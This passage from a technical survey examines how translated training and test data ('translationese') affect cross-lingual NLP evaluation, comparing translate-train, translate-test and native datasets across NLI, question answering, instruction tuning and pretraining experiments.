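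Compared with training on original English, training on the 13 translated datasets gives scores that average 1.2 points higher on machine-translated test items, 0.2 lower on post-edited ones and 2.2 lower on native ones. Relative to English, translated training data therefore does 2.0 to 3.4 points worse on native items than on translated ones, a drop about as large as the fall in translate-train gains in the earlier comparison. This pattern is hard to explain without some effect of matching between training and test data. If English were simply a better language to train in, it should also have given higher scores on the translated items.

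Heredia and colleagues suggest that closeness to Basque and shared loanwords matter more on the native set. This might explain why Spanish, which is spoken alongside Basque, does best among the translated languages, but it explains less convincingly why English does best overall. Some of the differences, particularly between Spanish and English, are within the noise, but chance alone would be unlikely to put English ahead of all 14 languages on one test and behind 12 of them on another.

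### Native training data in Chinese and Indonesian

*OCNLI* (2020) introduced a Chinese dataset with 50,000 training pairs, written from scratch by a procedure similar to MultiNLI's. Hu and colleagues (not the Hu of *XTREME*) used it to compare three kinds of training data for XLM-R.

| Training data | Native Chinese NLI | Chinese version of HANS | Antonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English (MultiNLI) | 72.0 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
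| MultiNLI machine-translated into Chinese | 72.6 | 57.7 | 55.5 |
| Native Chinese (OCNLI) | 79.2 | 61.8 | 71.3 |

On native Chinese, translate-train scores only 0.6 points higher than zero-shot transfer, so training on translated Chinese helps this model very little. It also lowered scores in the other two columns, by nine points on the Chinese version of HANS and by ten points on antonyms, and overall accuracy does not show these drops. Antonym scores had also fallen in the English experiments.

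The native pairs raised accuracy by more than six points over either kind of MultiNLI data, though there were only about an eighth as many of them. *OCNLI* also reports that around 25,000 native pairs were enough for a Chinese RoBERTa model to match its accuracy when trained on the full translated set. But OCNLI's training and test pairs come from the same annotation project, so a model trained on them can learn the habits of the project's writers along with Chinese, and these experiments can't separate the two.

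The Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* (2021) has a test set written by experts, who wrote none of its native training data. On this test set, translate-train beat training on the native data by 5.4 points and had the best score of all the methods tested. *IndoNLI* suggests that this is because translated MultiNLI contains more examples resembling the experts' pairs. Native training data is therefore not always better for native tests, at least when different kinds of people wrote the training and test items.

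### Hebrew and the meaning of "neutral"

Hebrew had no native NLI dataset until Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, built one without asking anyone to write new pairs. Their dataset, HENTAILMENT, converts existing Hebrew collections of questions, summaries and paraphrases into 173,460 pairs. The premise is always native text. The hypothesis depends on the label:

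- **Entailment:** a human-written summary or paraphrase of the premise, or a question and its correct answer, which a language model combines into a statement.
- **Contradiction:** an entailed hypothesis with one detail changed by rule, such as a year or a name. A language model discards failed edits.
- **Neutral:** a hypothesis written for a different document on a similar topic.

In one contradiction, the rule changed the year in "The inflation rate in Israel in 1952 was 66%" to 1949. Two native speakers labelled 315 test items without seeing the official labels, and matched them 83% and 89% of the time.

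Keinan and Tsarfaty compared this dataset with HebNLI, a machine translation of MultiNLI into Hebrew. Their hypothesis-only classifiers found fewer cues in the native-derived data than in HebNLI, but still scored above chance (33.3%) on it.

| Hypothesis-only classifier | HENTAILMENT | HebNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word weights | 40.7% | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuned multilingual model | 42.4% | 57.8% |

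They then fine-tuned six language models on 15,000 HebNLI pairs and tested them on both datasets. The baseline is the same model prompted without any NLI training, whereas in zero-shot transfer the model has already trained on English pairs. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, from 0 to 100. The last column gives the share of neutral HENTAILMENT pairs that each model labeled as contradictions before and after fine-tuning.

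| Model | HebNLI score before fine-tuning | Change on HebNLI | Average change on HENTAILMENT | Neutral pairs called contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DictaLM 1.7B | 51.4 | +34.6 | +18.7 | 6% → 30% |
| DictaLM 24B | 63.2 | +26.8 | +7.5 | 14% → 30% |
| Hebatron | 64.9 | +25.3 | +1.1 | 19% → 40% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.6 | +14.2 | −26.4 | 2% → 75% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 76.0 | +15.2 | −28.5 | 3% → 67% |
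| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3 | +5.4 | −29.0 | 3% → 59% |

Fine-tuning improved all six models on translated pairs. On native-derived pairs, the weakest model gained almost 19 points, while the three strongest lost more than 26. The weakest had labeled 77% of items neutral before fine-tuning, so it probably benefited from learning the task itself. The strongest could already do the task, and their losses were almost entirely on neutral pairs. Their ability to tell entailments from contradictions fell by only 2 to 11 points.

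Training on translated text may not fully explain why these models did poorly on native Hebrew, because "neutral" also means different things in the two datasets. SNLI's pair about gymnasts and football players is a contradiction only if both sentences describe the same scene. MultiNLI's workers likewise wrote their hypotheses about the premise they were shown. HENTAILMENT's neutral hypotheses come from other documents, so many report different events. A model that has learned from HebNLI to assume a shared scene could well label such pairs contradictions.

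Keinan and Tsarfaty raise this difference but don't test which convention is better. One of their quality checks supports the difference as an explanation. They asked Qwen3.6, without fine-tuning, to verify the test labels using a differently worded prompt. It confirmed only 51% of the neutral pairs drawn from one collection of summaries and labeled the rest contradictions. The three strongest models had their largest drops on that collection. Changing the instructions can evidently produce some of the same shift without any translated training data.

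Training on English MultiNLI would have shown whether the convention or translation caused the shift, because the English data has the same convention without the translation, but the study did not include this condition. Its other results suggest that where a dataset comes from matters at least as much as whether it is translated. Fine-tuning on native-derived pairs from one question-answering collection raised the average HebNLI score by 7.1 points, while pairs from a news-summary collection lowered it by 10.8. Fine-tuning on LCHAIM, a second translated dataset, lowered HebNLI scores by 3.4 points even though both datasets are translated from English.

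### How much each explanation can claim

Translate-train can help through practice in the language or by matching translated training data to translated test data. Only Spanish and Basque have gains on translated and native test sets that can be compared, so any estimate of the two effects has to rest on them. The effect of practice would equal the gain on native text if mismatch did no harm, and the gain on translated text if matching brought no benefit, so it should lie between those two gains.

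| Language and model | Gain on translated items | Gain on native items | Share of the translated-test gain due to practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, XLM-R | +1.8 | +0.3 | at least 17% |
| Basque, XLM-R large | +2.7 | +2.6 | at least 96% |
| Basque, IXAmBERT | +3.4 | +1.6 | at least 47% |
| Basque, mBERT | +14.7 | +10.4 | at least 71% |

For Spanish, the experiment with Finnish training data narrows the range. Training on Finnish produced 1.4 of the 1.8 points without any practice in Spanish, so translated text in general accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gain, leaving about 0.4 points for practice. On the post-edited Basque items, practice accounts for roughly half the gain or more in every model, and about 70% on average. These Basque shares are minimums, and the true ones are probably somewhat higher, because the gains from TEA's correction suggest that mismatch lowers scores.

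The gains differ across languages as the practice explanation predicts. XLM-R gained 0.3 points on native Spanish, 0.6 on native Chinese and 2.6 on native Basque, for which it had much less pretraining text. On Basque, mBERT started far behind XLM-R and gained four times as much. When a model already handles a language well, translate-train's advantage on a translated benchmark comes mostly from the match between translated training data and translated test data, so speakers of the language will see little of it. For a language the model handles poorly, most of the gain carries over to text originally written in that language.

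## What does translate-test lose, and can it be recovered?

Under translate-test, an English model labels a machine translation of the input, so it doesn't have to process Swahili or Urdu. If it scores lower than on comparable English text, the translation must be responsible, and this can happen in two ways. First, the translation may lose something the answer depends on. If a system translates the Spanish "apenas llovió" ("it hardly rained") as "it just rained," even a perfect reader of English will get questions about the weather wrong. Second, the translation may be accurate but unlike the text the model trained on, as when "children" in a premise becomes "kids" in the hypothesis. Only a better translation can fix the first problem, but training the model on similar text may fix the second.

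### Separating the two losses

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, found a way to estimate both losses from English data alone. They machine-translated an English training set and test set into another language and back, then compared models trained and tested on different combinations of original and round-trip text:

information lost = [acc(original, original) − acc(round trip, round trip)] / 2

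mismatch = [acc(round trip, round trip) − acc(original, round trip)] / 2

Each pair of brackets lists the training text first and the test text second. The first formula compares two cases where training and test text match, so mismatch can't explain a difference between them. The second formula changes only the training text.

Suppose a model scores 90% when trained and tested on original text, 86% when trained and tested on round-trip text, and 82% when trained on original text and tested on round-trip text. Lost information accounts for (90 − 86) / 2 = 2 points, and the mismatch between training and test text accounts for (86 − 82) / 2 = 2 points. Translate-test should therefore lower this model's score by about 4 points, of which better-matched training data could recover 2.

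Artetxe and colleagues divide by two because a round trip involves two translations, while translate-test involves one. This assumes that both translations do equal damage, which may not hold for a language like Oromo, because a system may be much better at writing English than Oromo. If translation out of English did three-quarters of the damage in the example, the information lost under translate-test would be 1 point instead of 2.

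Artetxe and colleagues also count any superficial patterns that translation removes as "information lost", so the term covers weakened spurious cues as well as lost meaning. In the earlier invented example of a model that relies only on word overlap, accuracy fell from 75% to 67.5% after translation, and retraining raised it to 70%. Every translation in that example preserved the meaning, but the formulas would still give 2.5 points of information lost and 1.25 points of mismatch.

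### What the other methods lose

The same approach can estimate the losses of zero-shot transfer and translate-train, which depend on a multilingual model. Such a model may be worse at English than a comparable English-only model, and worse again at the target language. It may also lose accuracy because it trains in one language and is tested in another, which Artetxe and colleagues call misalignment:

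weaker English = acc of English-only model(original, original) − acc(original, original)

weaker target language = acc(original, original) − acc(target, target) − information lost

misalignment = acc(target, target) − acc(original, target) − mismatch

Here "target" means English data machine-translated into the target language. To continue the example, suppose the English-only model scores 92%. The multilingual model, tested in the target language, scores 83% when trained in that language and 78% when trained on English. Each method then has the following losses.

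| Source of loss (points) | Zero-shot | Translate-train | Translate-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker English | 2 | 2 | – |
| Weaker target language | 5 | 5 | – |
| Misalignment | 3 | – | – |
| Information lost in translation | – | – | 2 |
| Mismatch of original and translated text | – | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Translate-train has no entry for lost information because the test text is not translated. Translation errors in the training data count as mismatch instead.

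Artetxe and colleagues made these estimates for 15 target languages, from German and Spanish to Malagasy and Odia. Most of the damage from machine translation came from lost information, with a smaller but noticeable part due to mismatch. The damage was greatest on multiple-choice science questions, which contain technical terms and answer options that make little sense on their own. It was small on a test of five-sentence stories in simple language. Mismatch was largest on XNLI.

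The multilingual model's weaknesses mattered most on tasks that require common sense or factual knowledge, and hardly at all on predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. Misalignment was mostly small, meaning the model transferred what it had learned about the task fairly well, although it was often worse at the target language than at English.

These estimates come from one training run per condition, though averaging over languages reduces the noise somewhat. Because all the test data starts as English, the estimates can't reflect other differences between real test sets, such as Swahili speakers asking about different things than English speakers do.

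### Two repairs

Artetxe and colleagues used six tasks in their main experiments: inference (XNLI), paraphrases (PAWS-X), Amazon reviews (MARC), everyday causes and effects (XCOPA), story endings (XStoryCloze) and school exams (EXAMS). They translated with the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB and averaged each score over five training runs. They tried to reduce the mismatch between the original training text and the translated test text by adapting both.

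One repair trains the translation system to produce English in the style of the training set. The team machine-translated the English training examples into each target language, then fine-tuned NLLB to turn those translations back into the original English. One version translated each sentence separately. The other, which they call document-level, translated the premise and hypothesis together, so it could use "children" in both.

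The other repair makes the training data more like the translations. The team translated the English training examples into every target language and back, then added the results to the originals. The table shows RoBERTa's average XNLI accuracy under translate-test.

| Translation of the test items | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Official translations supplied with XNLI | Original English | 76.8 |
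| NLLB | Original English | 79.9 |
| NLLB, adapted sentence by sentence | Original English | 80.8 |
| NLLB, adapted at document level | Original English | 83.8 |
| NLLB | Original and round-trip English | 85.2 |
| NLLB, adapted at document level | Original and round-trip English | 85.9 |

Adapting the translation system at document level added 3.9 points, and round-trip training data added 5.3. Together they added 6.0, less than the 9.2-point sum of their separate gains, so they seem to fix largely the same problem.

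Moving from sentence-level to document-level adaptation accounted for 3.0 of the 3.9 points. This is close to the direct comparison of joint and separate translation that the 2020 work lacked. It strengthens the case that separate translation lowers XNLI scores, but overlap may not be the reason, because context also helps a system choose the right meaning of an ambiguous word. NLLB may also have learned the habits of MultiNLI's crowdworkers during fine-tuning. It could then put some of the old cues back into the test items, which would raise scores without making the translations more accurate.

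Some of the gain from round-trip training could come from more varied data, since using 14 target languages gives the enlarged training set 15 versions of every pair. In the 2020 experiments, though, replacing the original pairs with a single round-trip version raised RoBERTa's score by up to 4.6 points without adding any data. Extra data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 5.3-point gain.

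### Translation quality

Switching from the official XNLI translations to NLLB raised translate-test scores by 3.1 points. For translate-train, it raised XLM-R's score from 83.3% to 83.5%, or to 84.3% when NLLB chose words partly at random. One sentence in the study swaps the two methods when it gives these figures, but its tables show which is which. Translate-test is probably more sensitive to translation quality because a mistranslated test item can directly cause a wrong answer, while a mistranslated training pair is one among several hundred thousand.

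Many earlier comparisons therefore depended on whichever translations came with the benchmark. On XCOPA, the official translations gave a score of 75.9%, against 72.9% for NLLB's. Artetxe and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why earlier researchers found translate-test the best method on XCOPA and the worst on XNLI.

### Where translate-train stayed ahead

The next table compares the methods on all six tasks. "Repaired" means both repairs are in place. DeBERTa is a stronger English-only model than RoBERTa.

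| Task | Zero-shot, XLM-R | Translate-train, XLM-R | Translate-test, RoBERTa | Repaired, RoBERTa | Repaired, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 80.1 | 84.3 | 79.9 | 85.9 | 86.7 |
| PAWS-X | 87.1 | 90.7 | 87.3 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 60.6 | 60.8 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| XCOPA | 69.1 | 67.6 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| XStoryCloze | 84.6 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| EXAMS | 36.0 | 35.2 | 36.3 | 36.4 | 46.0 |

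Translate-train still beat translate-test on PAWS-X paraphrases and Amazon reviews, even when translate-test had both repairs and the stronger model. The decomposition explains the result for reviews. Predicting a star rating takes little knowledge, so XLM-R loses almost nothing by being multilingual, and translating the review only adds noise. PAWS-X pairs often differ only in word order, which translation could easily disturb.

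Translate-test's large leads on XCOPA and XStoryCloze come mostly from the English-only models. When both methods used XLM-R, translate-train averaged 70.9% over the six tasks and repaired translate-test averaged 70.8%. Translate-test still has a practical advantage because it allows developers to use the best available English model, but its leads aren't evidence that translating the input is inherently better than translating the training data.

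### Test items translated twice

When a customer writes a message in Spanish, a translate-test system translates it into English once. XNLI's Spanish items were translated from English, so the system translates them back. This makes XNLI an unrealistic test of translate-test and could bias the results in either direction.

Artetxe and colleagues point out that the artifacts found in the 2020 experiments put translate-test at a disadvantage, so it may look worse than it is. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) gives a rough idea of the combined loss from translating into African languages and back. Human translators had translated several English benchmarks into these languages, and when a machine translated them back into English, language models generally scored 5% to 25% lower than on the original English. The drop was consistently smallest for Afrikaans, a close relative of English.

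Text that was translated from English may be easier to translate back into English than text originally written in another language. A Spanish writer might say that a friend "me dejó plantado" (literally "left me planted"), while a translator working from "didn't show up" would more likely write "no apareció," which is easy to translate back. The content of a translated test also comes from an English-speaking setting, which suits an English model. Native prompts can lose more in translation. On *CulturALL* (2026), a benchmark of questions that depend on local culture, translating native prompts into English gave an accuracy of 36.40%, 8.08% lower than with the original wording. *CulturALL* suggests that translation may dilute the cultural context.

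Which bias is stronger probably depends on the task. XNLI probably understates translate-test's performance, because translators handled its short sentences separately and repairing the mismatch brought large gains. A translated test of general knowledge could well overstate the method's performance on questions that people in Kenya or Peru actually ask.

### Reviews and news written in each language

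Customers wrote the Amazon reviews in their own languages, so translate-test translates them only once. Round-trip training data still raised RoBERTa's accuracy on them from 57.6% to 58.8%, and both repairs together raised it to 59.1%. The mismatch therefore isn't just a by-product of translated benchmarks, though it seems to matter much less here than on XNLI, where the corresponding gain was 6.0 points. That may be because the reviews were not translated beforehand, or because each review is a single text, so translation can't reduce the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis.

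Oh, Ko and Yun (2022), in *Synergy with Translation Artifacts for Training and Inference in Multilingual Tasks*, ran a cleaner test on the same reviews and on news articles, which were also original text. They trained multilingual BERT on original English plus either original text in the other languages or a round-trip translation of that text, with the same amount of data in both cases. They tested each model on original text and on that text machine-translated into English.

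| Data and training text | Tested on original text | Tested on translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, original | 62.0 | 56.2 |
| Amazon reviews, round trip | 60.4 | 56.8 |
| News (1,000 training articles), original | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| News (1,000 training articles), round trip | 90.6 | 87.7 |

In both datasets, models did better when the training text matched the test text. In the right-hand column, the training and test languages differ, yet a model trained on round-trip German did slightly better on English translations than one trained on original German, so it must have learned something about translated text that carries over from German to English. But the gains are only 0.6 and 0.5 points, and the Spanish reviews went the other way, from 57.7% to 57.2%. For ordinary single texts in well-supported languages, the mismatch appears to lower scores by about a point.

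### Low-resource languages

Round-trip training can help far more when the translation is poor. Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, tested it on inference in Indigenous languages of the Americas, sentiment in languages of Indonesia, and named entity recognition (marking names of people, places and organisations) in African languages. The table covers only languages that NLLB supports, and XLM-R was pretrained on little or no text in most of them. All scores are for XLM-R, and both the round-trip and translate-train data include the original English.

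| Method | AmericasNLI (inference) | NusaX (sentiment) | MasakhaNER (names) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 44.7 | 71.2 | 47.9 |
| Translate-train | 62.4 | 79.7 | 64.1 |
| Translate-test | 52.9 | 80.9 | 54.1 |
| Translate-test, round-trip training | 63.1 | 81.6 | 53.6 |

On inference, round-trip training added 10.2 points, about twice as much as on XNLI, and raised translate-test to the level of translate-train. On sentiment it added less than a point, and on names it slightly lowered the score. Ebing and Glavaš got the best results on inference (66.1%) and sentiment (83.9%) by also translating the data into Chinese, Russian and Turkish, training a separate model for each language, and averaging the predictions.

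Their comparison with Google Translate helps explain the large gain on inference. Google's translations of Aymara, Guarani and Quechua were apparently much better than NLLB's, since they raised ordinary translate-test from 52.9% to 64.8%. Round-trip training added another 4.3 points, bringing it to 69.1%, but this was less than half the gain with NLLB. Much of the gain with NLLB therefore probably came from learning to cope with bad translations. Switching to Google made almost no difference to translate-train, which went from 62.9% to 63.1%.

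Such training cannot make up for a translation that misses the meaning. For languages that NLLB does not support, Ebing and Glavaš translated the text as if it were in the most similar supported language. XLM-R averaged 46.3% over the three tasks under translate-test and 47.4% with round-trip training, both well below its zero-shot score of 54.1%. Translate-train still worked, averaging up to 60.5%, because it requires only a good translation into a related language, from which XLM-R can transfer to the unsupported one.

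The poor results on names had a different cause, the step that maps labels back to the original text. After an English model marks a name in the translation, software must find the corresponding words in the original. *The Devil Is in the Word Alignment Details* (Ebing and Glavaš, 2025) found that this step is sensitive to apparently trivial choices. Splitting the English translation into words with an English tokenizer, instead of only at spaces, raised DeBERTa's translate-test score on the African languages from 59.8 to 72.7. With such improvements, XLM-R scored 72.3 under translate-test, compared with 67.1 under translate-train. On a second task, marking the details in spoken-style commands, translate-train still led by 82.7 to 80.2. It is therefore worth checking how labels are mapped back to the original text before blaming translationese for a loss under translate-test.

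### Questions about images

*Translation Deserves Better* (2024) tested the mismatch on visual question answering, where a model answers a short question about a picture. Human annotators had translated the English test questions into seven languages, including Bengali, German and Korean, and Google Translate then put them back into English for translate-test. The researchers trained 12 models on either the original English questions or a version that NLLB had translated into German and back. As in the 2020 experiments, the translated questions replaced the originals. Here is the average accuracy of the 12 models.

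| Training questions | Original English test | Round-trip English test | Translate-test, seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 56.91 | 50.37 | 51.82 |
| Round trip through German | 55.13 | 52.81 | 53.14 |
| Both, for half as many passes | 56.52 | – | 53.86 |

For all 12 models, training on round-trip questions raised average accuracy on translated questions and lowered it on original ones. Training on both round-trip and original questions gave the best translate-test score and kept most of the accuracy on original English.

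Applying the formulas from the start of this section to these averages gives an information loss of (56.91 − 52.81) / 2 = 2.1 points and a mismatch of (52.81 − 50.37) / 2 = 1.2 points, so translate-test from German should lose about 3.3 points. The actual loss for German was 2.8. This is only a loose check on the halving assumption, because the German test questions came from human translators and Google, not from NLLB. The loss averaged 5.1 points across all seven languages, so an estimate based on German would understate the loss for Korean or Chinese.

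The researchers also looked for direct evidence that style, and not just mistranslation, was misleading the models. They selected 200 Korean questions that one model got wrong after training on original English but right after training on round-trip text. Two native speakers found that more than 60% of them had no crucial translation error. Most of these were paraphrases of the English originals. The sample contains only questions that round-trip training had fixed, so the result doesn't show that style causes 60% of all translate-test failures.

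In a second analysis, which covers all the questions, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish original from round-trip English. It was 87% accurate, and they used it to split the translated questions into a more human-like half and a more machine-like half.

| Training questions | More machine-like half | More human-like half |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 48.60 | 53.56 |
| Round trip | 51.98 | 53.85 |

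Round-trip training added 3.4 points on the machine-like half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half, as we would expect if the model had adapted to traces of translation. But machine-like questions may also contain more errors, so the split does not fully separate style from accuracy.

The quality of the round trip also matters. Training on questions round-tripped through a small, weak translation model gave 51.25% accuracy on Google's translations, compared with 51.92% for training on the original English and 53.18% for using the best NLLB model. A bad round trip evidently garbles enough questions to cancel out the benefit of a closer match.

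### Combining the two methods

Translate-train and translate-test make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them can help. Oh and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on original English and machine translations into the target languages. At test time, they gave the model both the target-language text and its English translation, then averaged the two sets of predicted probabilities. On XNLI, the model scored 74.7% on the target-language text, 75.3% on the English translations and 76.8% with the two combined. Scores on paraphrase, review and news datasets also improved by around a point over the better single method.

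Oh and colleagues credit translation artifacts for the gain. They had expected the model to give similar probabilities for a text and its translation, but for many of the corrected answers, it was confidently wrong on the original and confidently right on the translation. This shows that the two versions affect the model very differently, but not that artifacts are the reason. A model that is better at English than Thai would behave the same way, and translation did raise this model's Thai score from 67.8% to 71.3%. Averaging helps whenever two sets of predictions have different errors, whatever causes them.

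They also developed MUSC, a training method that pulls together the model's internal representations of original and translated texts with the same label, and trains the model on blends of two examples. MUSC raised the combined XNLI score from 76.8% to 77.7%.

### Skipping the written translation

A more radical repair is to skip the written translation. A translation system like NLLB has an encoder, which turns the source text into vectors, and a decoder, which turns the vectors into words in the target language. In *Self-Distillation for Model Stacking Unlocks Cross-Lingual NLU in 200+ Languages*, Schmidt, Borchert and colleagues (2024) removed the decoder and fed the encoder's vectors into a version of Llama 3, an open language model from Meta.

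Llama can't use those vectors without training. The team passed each English text through Llama in the usual way, and again through NLLB's encoder followed by Llama. They then adjusted a connecting layer and some small additions to Llama to minimise

loss = average squared difference between the two output vectors

After training for 10,000 steps on English text and then on the task, the combined model could handle other languages, because NLLB's encoder gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors in any language it supports. The combined model scored 81.4% on XNLI and 64.0% on AmericasNLI, while Llama under translate-test with the same NLLB model scored 78.7% and 52.0%.

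The second gain is large, but Schmidt and colleagues compared their method with translate-test without round-trip training, which they left out because it takes too much computation to repeat for each language. On AmericasNLI, Ebing and Glavaš had reached 63.1% with round-trip training and XLM-R, a much smaller model than Llama, though they used a larger version of NLLB. Retraining on written translations therefore works about as well as avoiding them, so most of the 12 points probably came from information that was still in the translated sentences but that the model needed training to use, rather than from information the decoder had destroyed.

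### Newer translation systems

Researchers tested the repairs described here with NLLB, Google Translate and similar systems, not with the large language models that now do much translation. These models should lose less information, at least for widely used languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had recent models translate texts through groups of languages and back, then scored the results with MQM, which deducts points for translation errors. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.0 for languages with plenty of text available and 89.9 for those with a moderate amount. Its average fell to 75.4 for African and South American languages with little text, and the next-best model scored only 43.7 on these.

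More accurate translation does not remove the mismatch, because a correct translation can still use a narrower vocabulary than original English, as Gemma's translations of web text did. On current evidence, round-trip training is worth trying for German or Spanish when a task compares two texts, but it is unlikely to bring more than a small gain when the task uses a single text. For languages like Quechua, the choice of translation system matters more. Translate-test scored higher on AmericasNLI with Google Translate and no special training than with NLLB and round-trip training.

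## Do large language models still depend on traces of translation?

The models in the earlier experiments learned a task from labelled examples, so researchers could swap original examples for translated ones and see what changed. A large language model (LLM) can often do the same task from a written instruction, or prompt, without labelled examples. It then has no task-specific training set in which traces of translation could correlate with labels.

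Translated text still reaches large language models by other routes. The web text used in pretraining contains translations. Developers often translate the examples used to train models to follow instructions, and some systems translate a user's prompt into English before answering it. LLMs also grade other models' answers, and may score translated wording higher or lower than original wording. The evidence on each route comes mostly from models released between 2023 and 2025, so it provides little information about the strongest models of late 2026.

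### Translated instruction data

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on requests paired with good answers. Most of this data is in English, and translating it is much cheaper than having people write more in other languages. In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether translated examples work as well as native ones, and whether translated benchmarks would reveal any difference. On one influential view, instruction tuning mainly teaches a model what a good answer looks like, so slightly unnatural wording should do little harm.

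Their native data consisted of 3,854 Spanish, 3,944 Chinese and 423 Russian examples from Aya, a collection that volunteers wrote in their own languages. For comparison, they translated the same number of English examples from Aya with Google Translate or with Command R, an LLM from Cohere. They then tuned eight models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 1.5 families, one language at a time. These models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and were current in April 2024.

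The table averages results over the four largest models, and its "translated" column also averages over the two translation systems. TyDi QA contains questions written by Russian speakers, and CMMLU contains exam questions from Chinese sources. MGSM is a set of school maths problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4-Turbo graded each of 50 answers from 1 to 5, so the maximum total is 250.

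| Test | Origin of the test | Tuned on native data | Tuned on translated data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA, Russian | Native | 33.3 | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| CMMLU, Chinese | Native | 58.0 | 55.5 | 2.5 |
| XQuAD, exact match | Human translation | 29.8 | 21.6 | 8.2 |
| Open-ended questions | Human translation | 194.9 | 140.2 | 54.7 |
| MGSM | Human translation | 33.9 | 33.5 | 0.4 |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 49.2 | 48.3 | 0.9 |

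Chen and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can show the difference if speakers wrote it in the test language or if the model has to generate its answer. MGSM and MMLU do not show it. Poor translation of the test isn't the reason, since a professional human translation of MMLU gave almost the same scores as the machine translation. MGSM does not fit the second condition neatly, because the model writes out its reasoning but is scored only on the final number. Perhaps what matters is whether the scoring depends on the wording of the answer.

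Translated training data had helped with translated test items on XNLI, but here it did worst on two translated tests, so a match between training and test text can't explain the results. The native and translated instruction data also differ in more than translation, because Spanish and English-speaking volunteers wrote different questions and answers. Native data still did better on XQuAD when any response containing the correct phrase counted as right. This suggests that its advantage there didn't arise only because translated examples taught longer answers, which an exact-match score penalises.

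The large difference on open-ended questions is less convincing than it looks. It appeared when GPT-4-Turbo graded answers to translated questions. On questions written directly in each language, the models tuned on native data had no advantage. When Command R+ graded answers to the translated questions, native data gave only the larger models an advantage, and it was slight. Chen and colleagues point out that either grader may have learned from translated instructions.

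To separate the effect of translation from that of content, they also translated the native Russian and Chinese examples into English and back. The round trip keeps what the volunteers wrote about but adds the flaws of machine translation. The same four models had the following average scores.

| Test | Native data | Native data after a round trip | Data translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
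| CMMLU, Chinese | 58.0 | 56.9 | 55.5 |
| TyDi QA, Russian | 33.3 | 30.7 | 30.7 |

Chen and colleagues infer that missing local knowledge may do more harm than flawed translation. Their Chinese results support this, since round-trip data beat data translated from English in all ten reported comparisons, even though it had been translated twice. Their Russian results do not, because native data lost its entire advantage after the round trip. The Russian results are also noisier. The training set was about a ninth the size of the Chinese one, and which kind of translated data did better depended on the translation system.

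Cutting the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, to a hundredth of its original value nearly eliminated the difference between native and translated data on every automatically scored test shown here. But the models then learned little from either kind of data, and Llama 2's XQuAD score with native data fell from 30.3 to 18.5. Tuning on eight languages at once narrowed the difference on CMMLU but not on XQuAD or the open-ended questions.

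More recent work suggests that tuning on translated data harms models' style as well as their knowledge. Kunz cites two 2026 studies in which models tuned on translated instructions developed weaker preferences for natural, idiomatic language. In the Hebrew inference experiments, tuning on translated pairs also lowered strong models' performance on native-derived text, but those experiments involved a change in what the labels mean.

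### Pretraining on translated text

Instruction tuning uses thousands of examples, but a model learns grammar during pretraining, which uses billions of words. Kunz trained small models on Gemma 3's translations into English, and the results give some idea of what a model picks up from translated text during pretraining. The models had 125 million parameters and trained on 100 megabytes of text, or a gigabyte where the source language had enough. Kunz compared them with models trained on native English web text.

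One of the tests was BLiMP, which consists of sentence pairs that differ by a single grammatical error. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The other tests measured perplexity on native English, where lower is better. These are some of the results for the models trained on a gigabyte.

| Training text | Perplexity on news | Perplexity on web text | BLiMP accuracy |
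|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 11.75 | 15.25 | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 14.21 | 20.96 | 74.4% |
| Translated from Tamil | 14.09 | 25.19 | 73.5% |
| Translated from Javanese | 15.40 | 24.68 | 69.0% |

None of the translated corpora matched native English on any of these measures. The gap on web text probably overstates the harm, because the native model trained on text from the same source as the test. On grammar, with 100 megabytes of training data, the models trained on translations scored between 63.3% and 67.7%, close to the native model, and the Swedish one slightly beat it. With a gigabyte, all of them fell behind the native model.

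The source language affected what the models trained on more data learned about grammar. The more its syntax resembled that of English, the better the model did on BLiMP (a correlation of 0.61). The quality of Gemma's translations did not predict BLiMP scores, although it strongly predicted perplexity, with correlations of about −0.8 or stronger. Better translation may therefore improve a model's English in general without removing traces of the source language's grammar. If so, interference, which is Toury's explanation of translationese, persists through both the translation and the training of a new model.

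The correlation with syntax is based on only 17 languages, and their web texts also differ in subject matter. Kunz notes that translation into English is the easy direction, so training on translated Swahili might harm a Swahili model more. It is an open question whether models thousands of times larger would learn to ignore these traces or reproduce them.

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) tested larger models (1.7 billion parameters) in the more common case where developers translate pretraining text into languages that lack it. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V3.1, compared how fluently these models and models trained on native text wrote. Models trained on translations from two versions of Tower+ did better in this comparison than those trained on translations from OPUS-MT, a weaker system. These differences had largely not shown up on multiple-choice benchmarks, much as the effect of translated instructions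 did not show up on MMLU.

### Translationese in what models write

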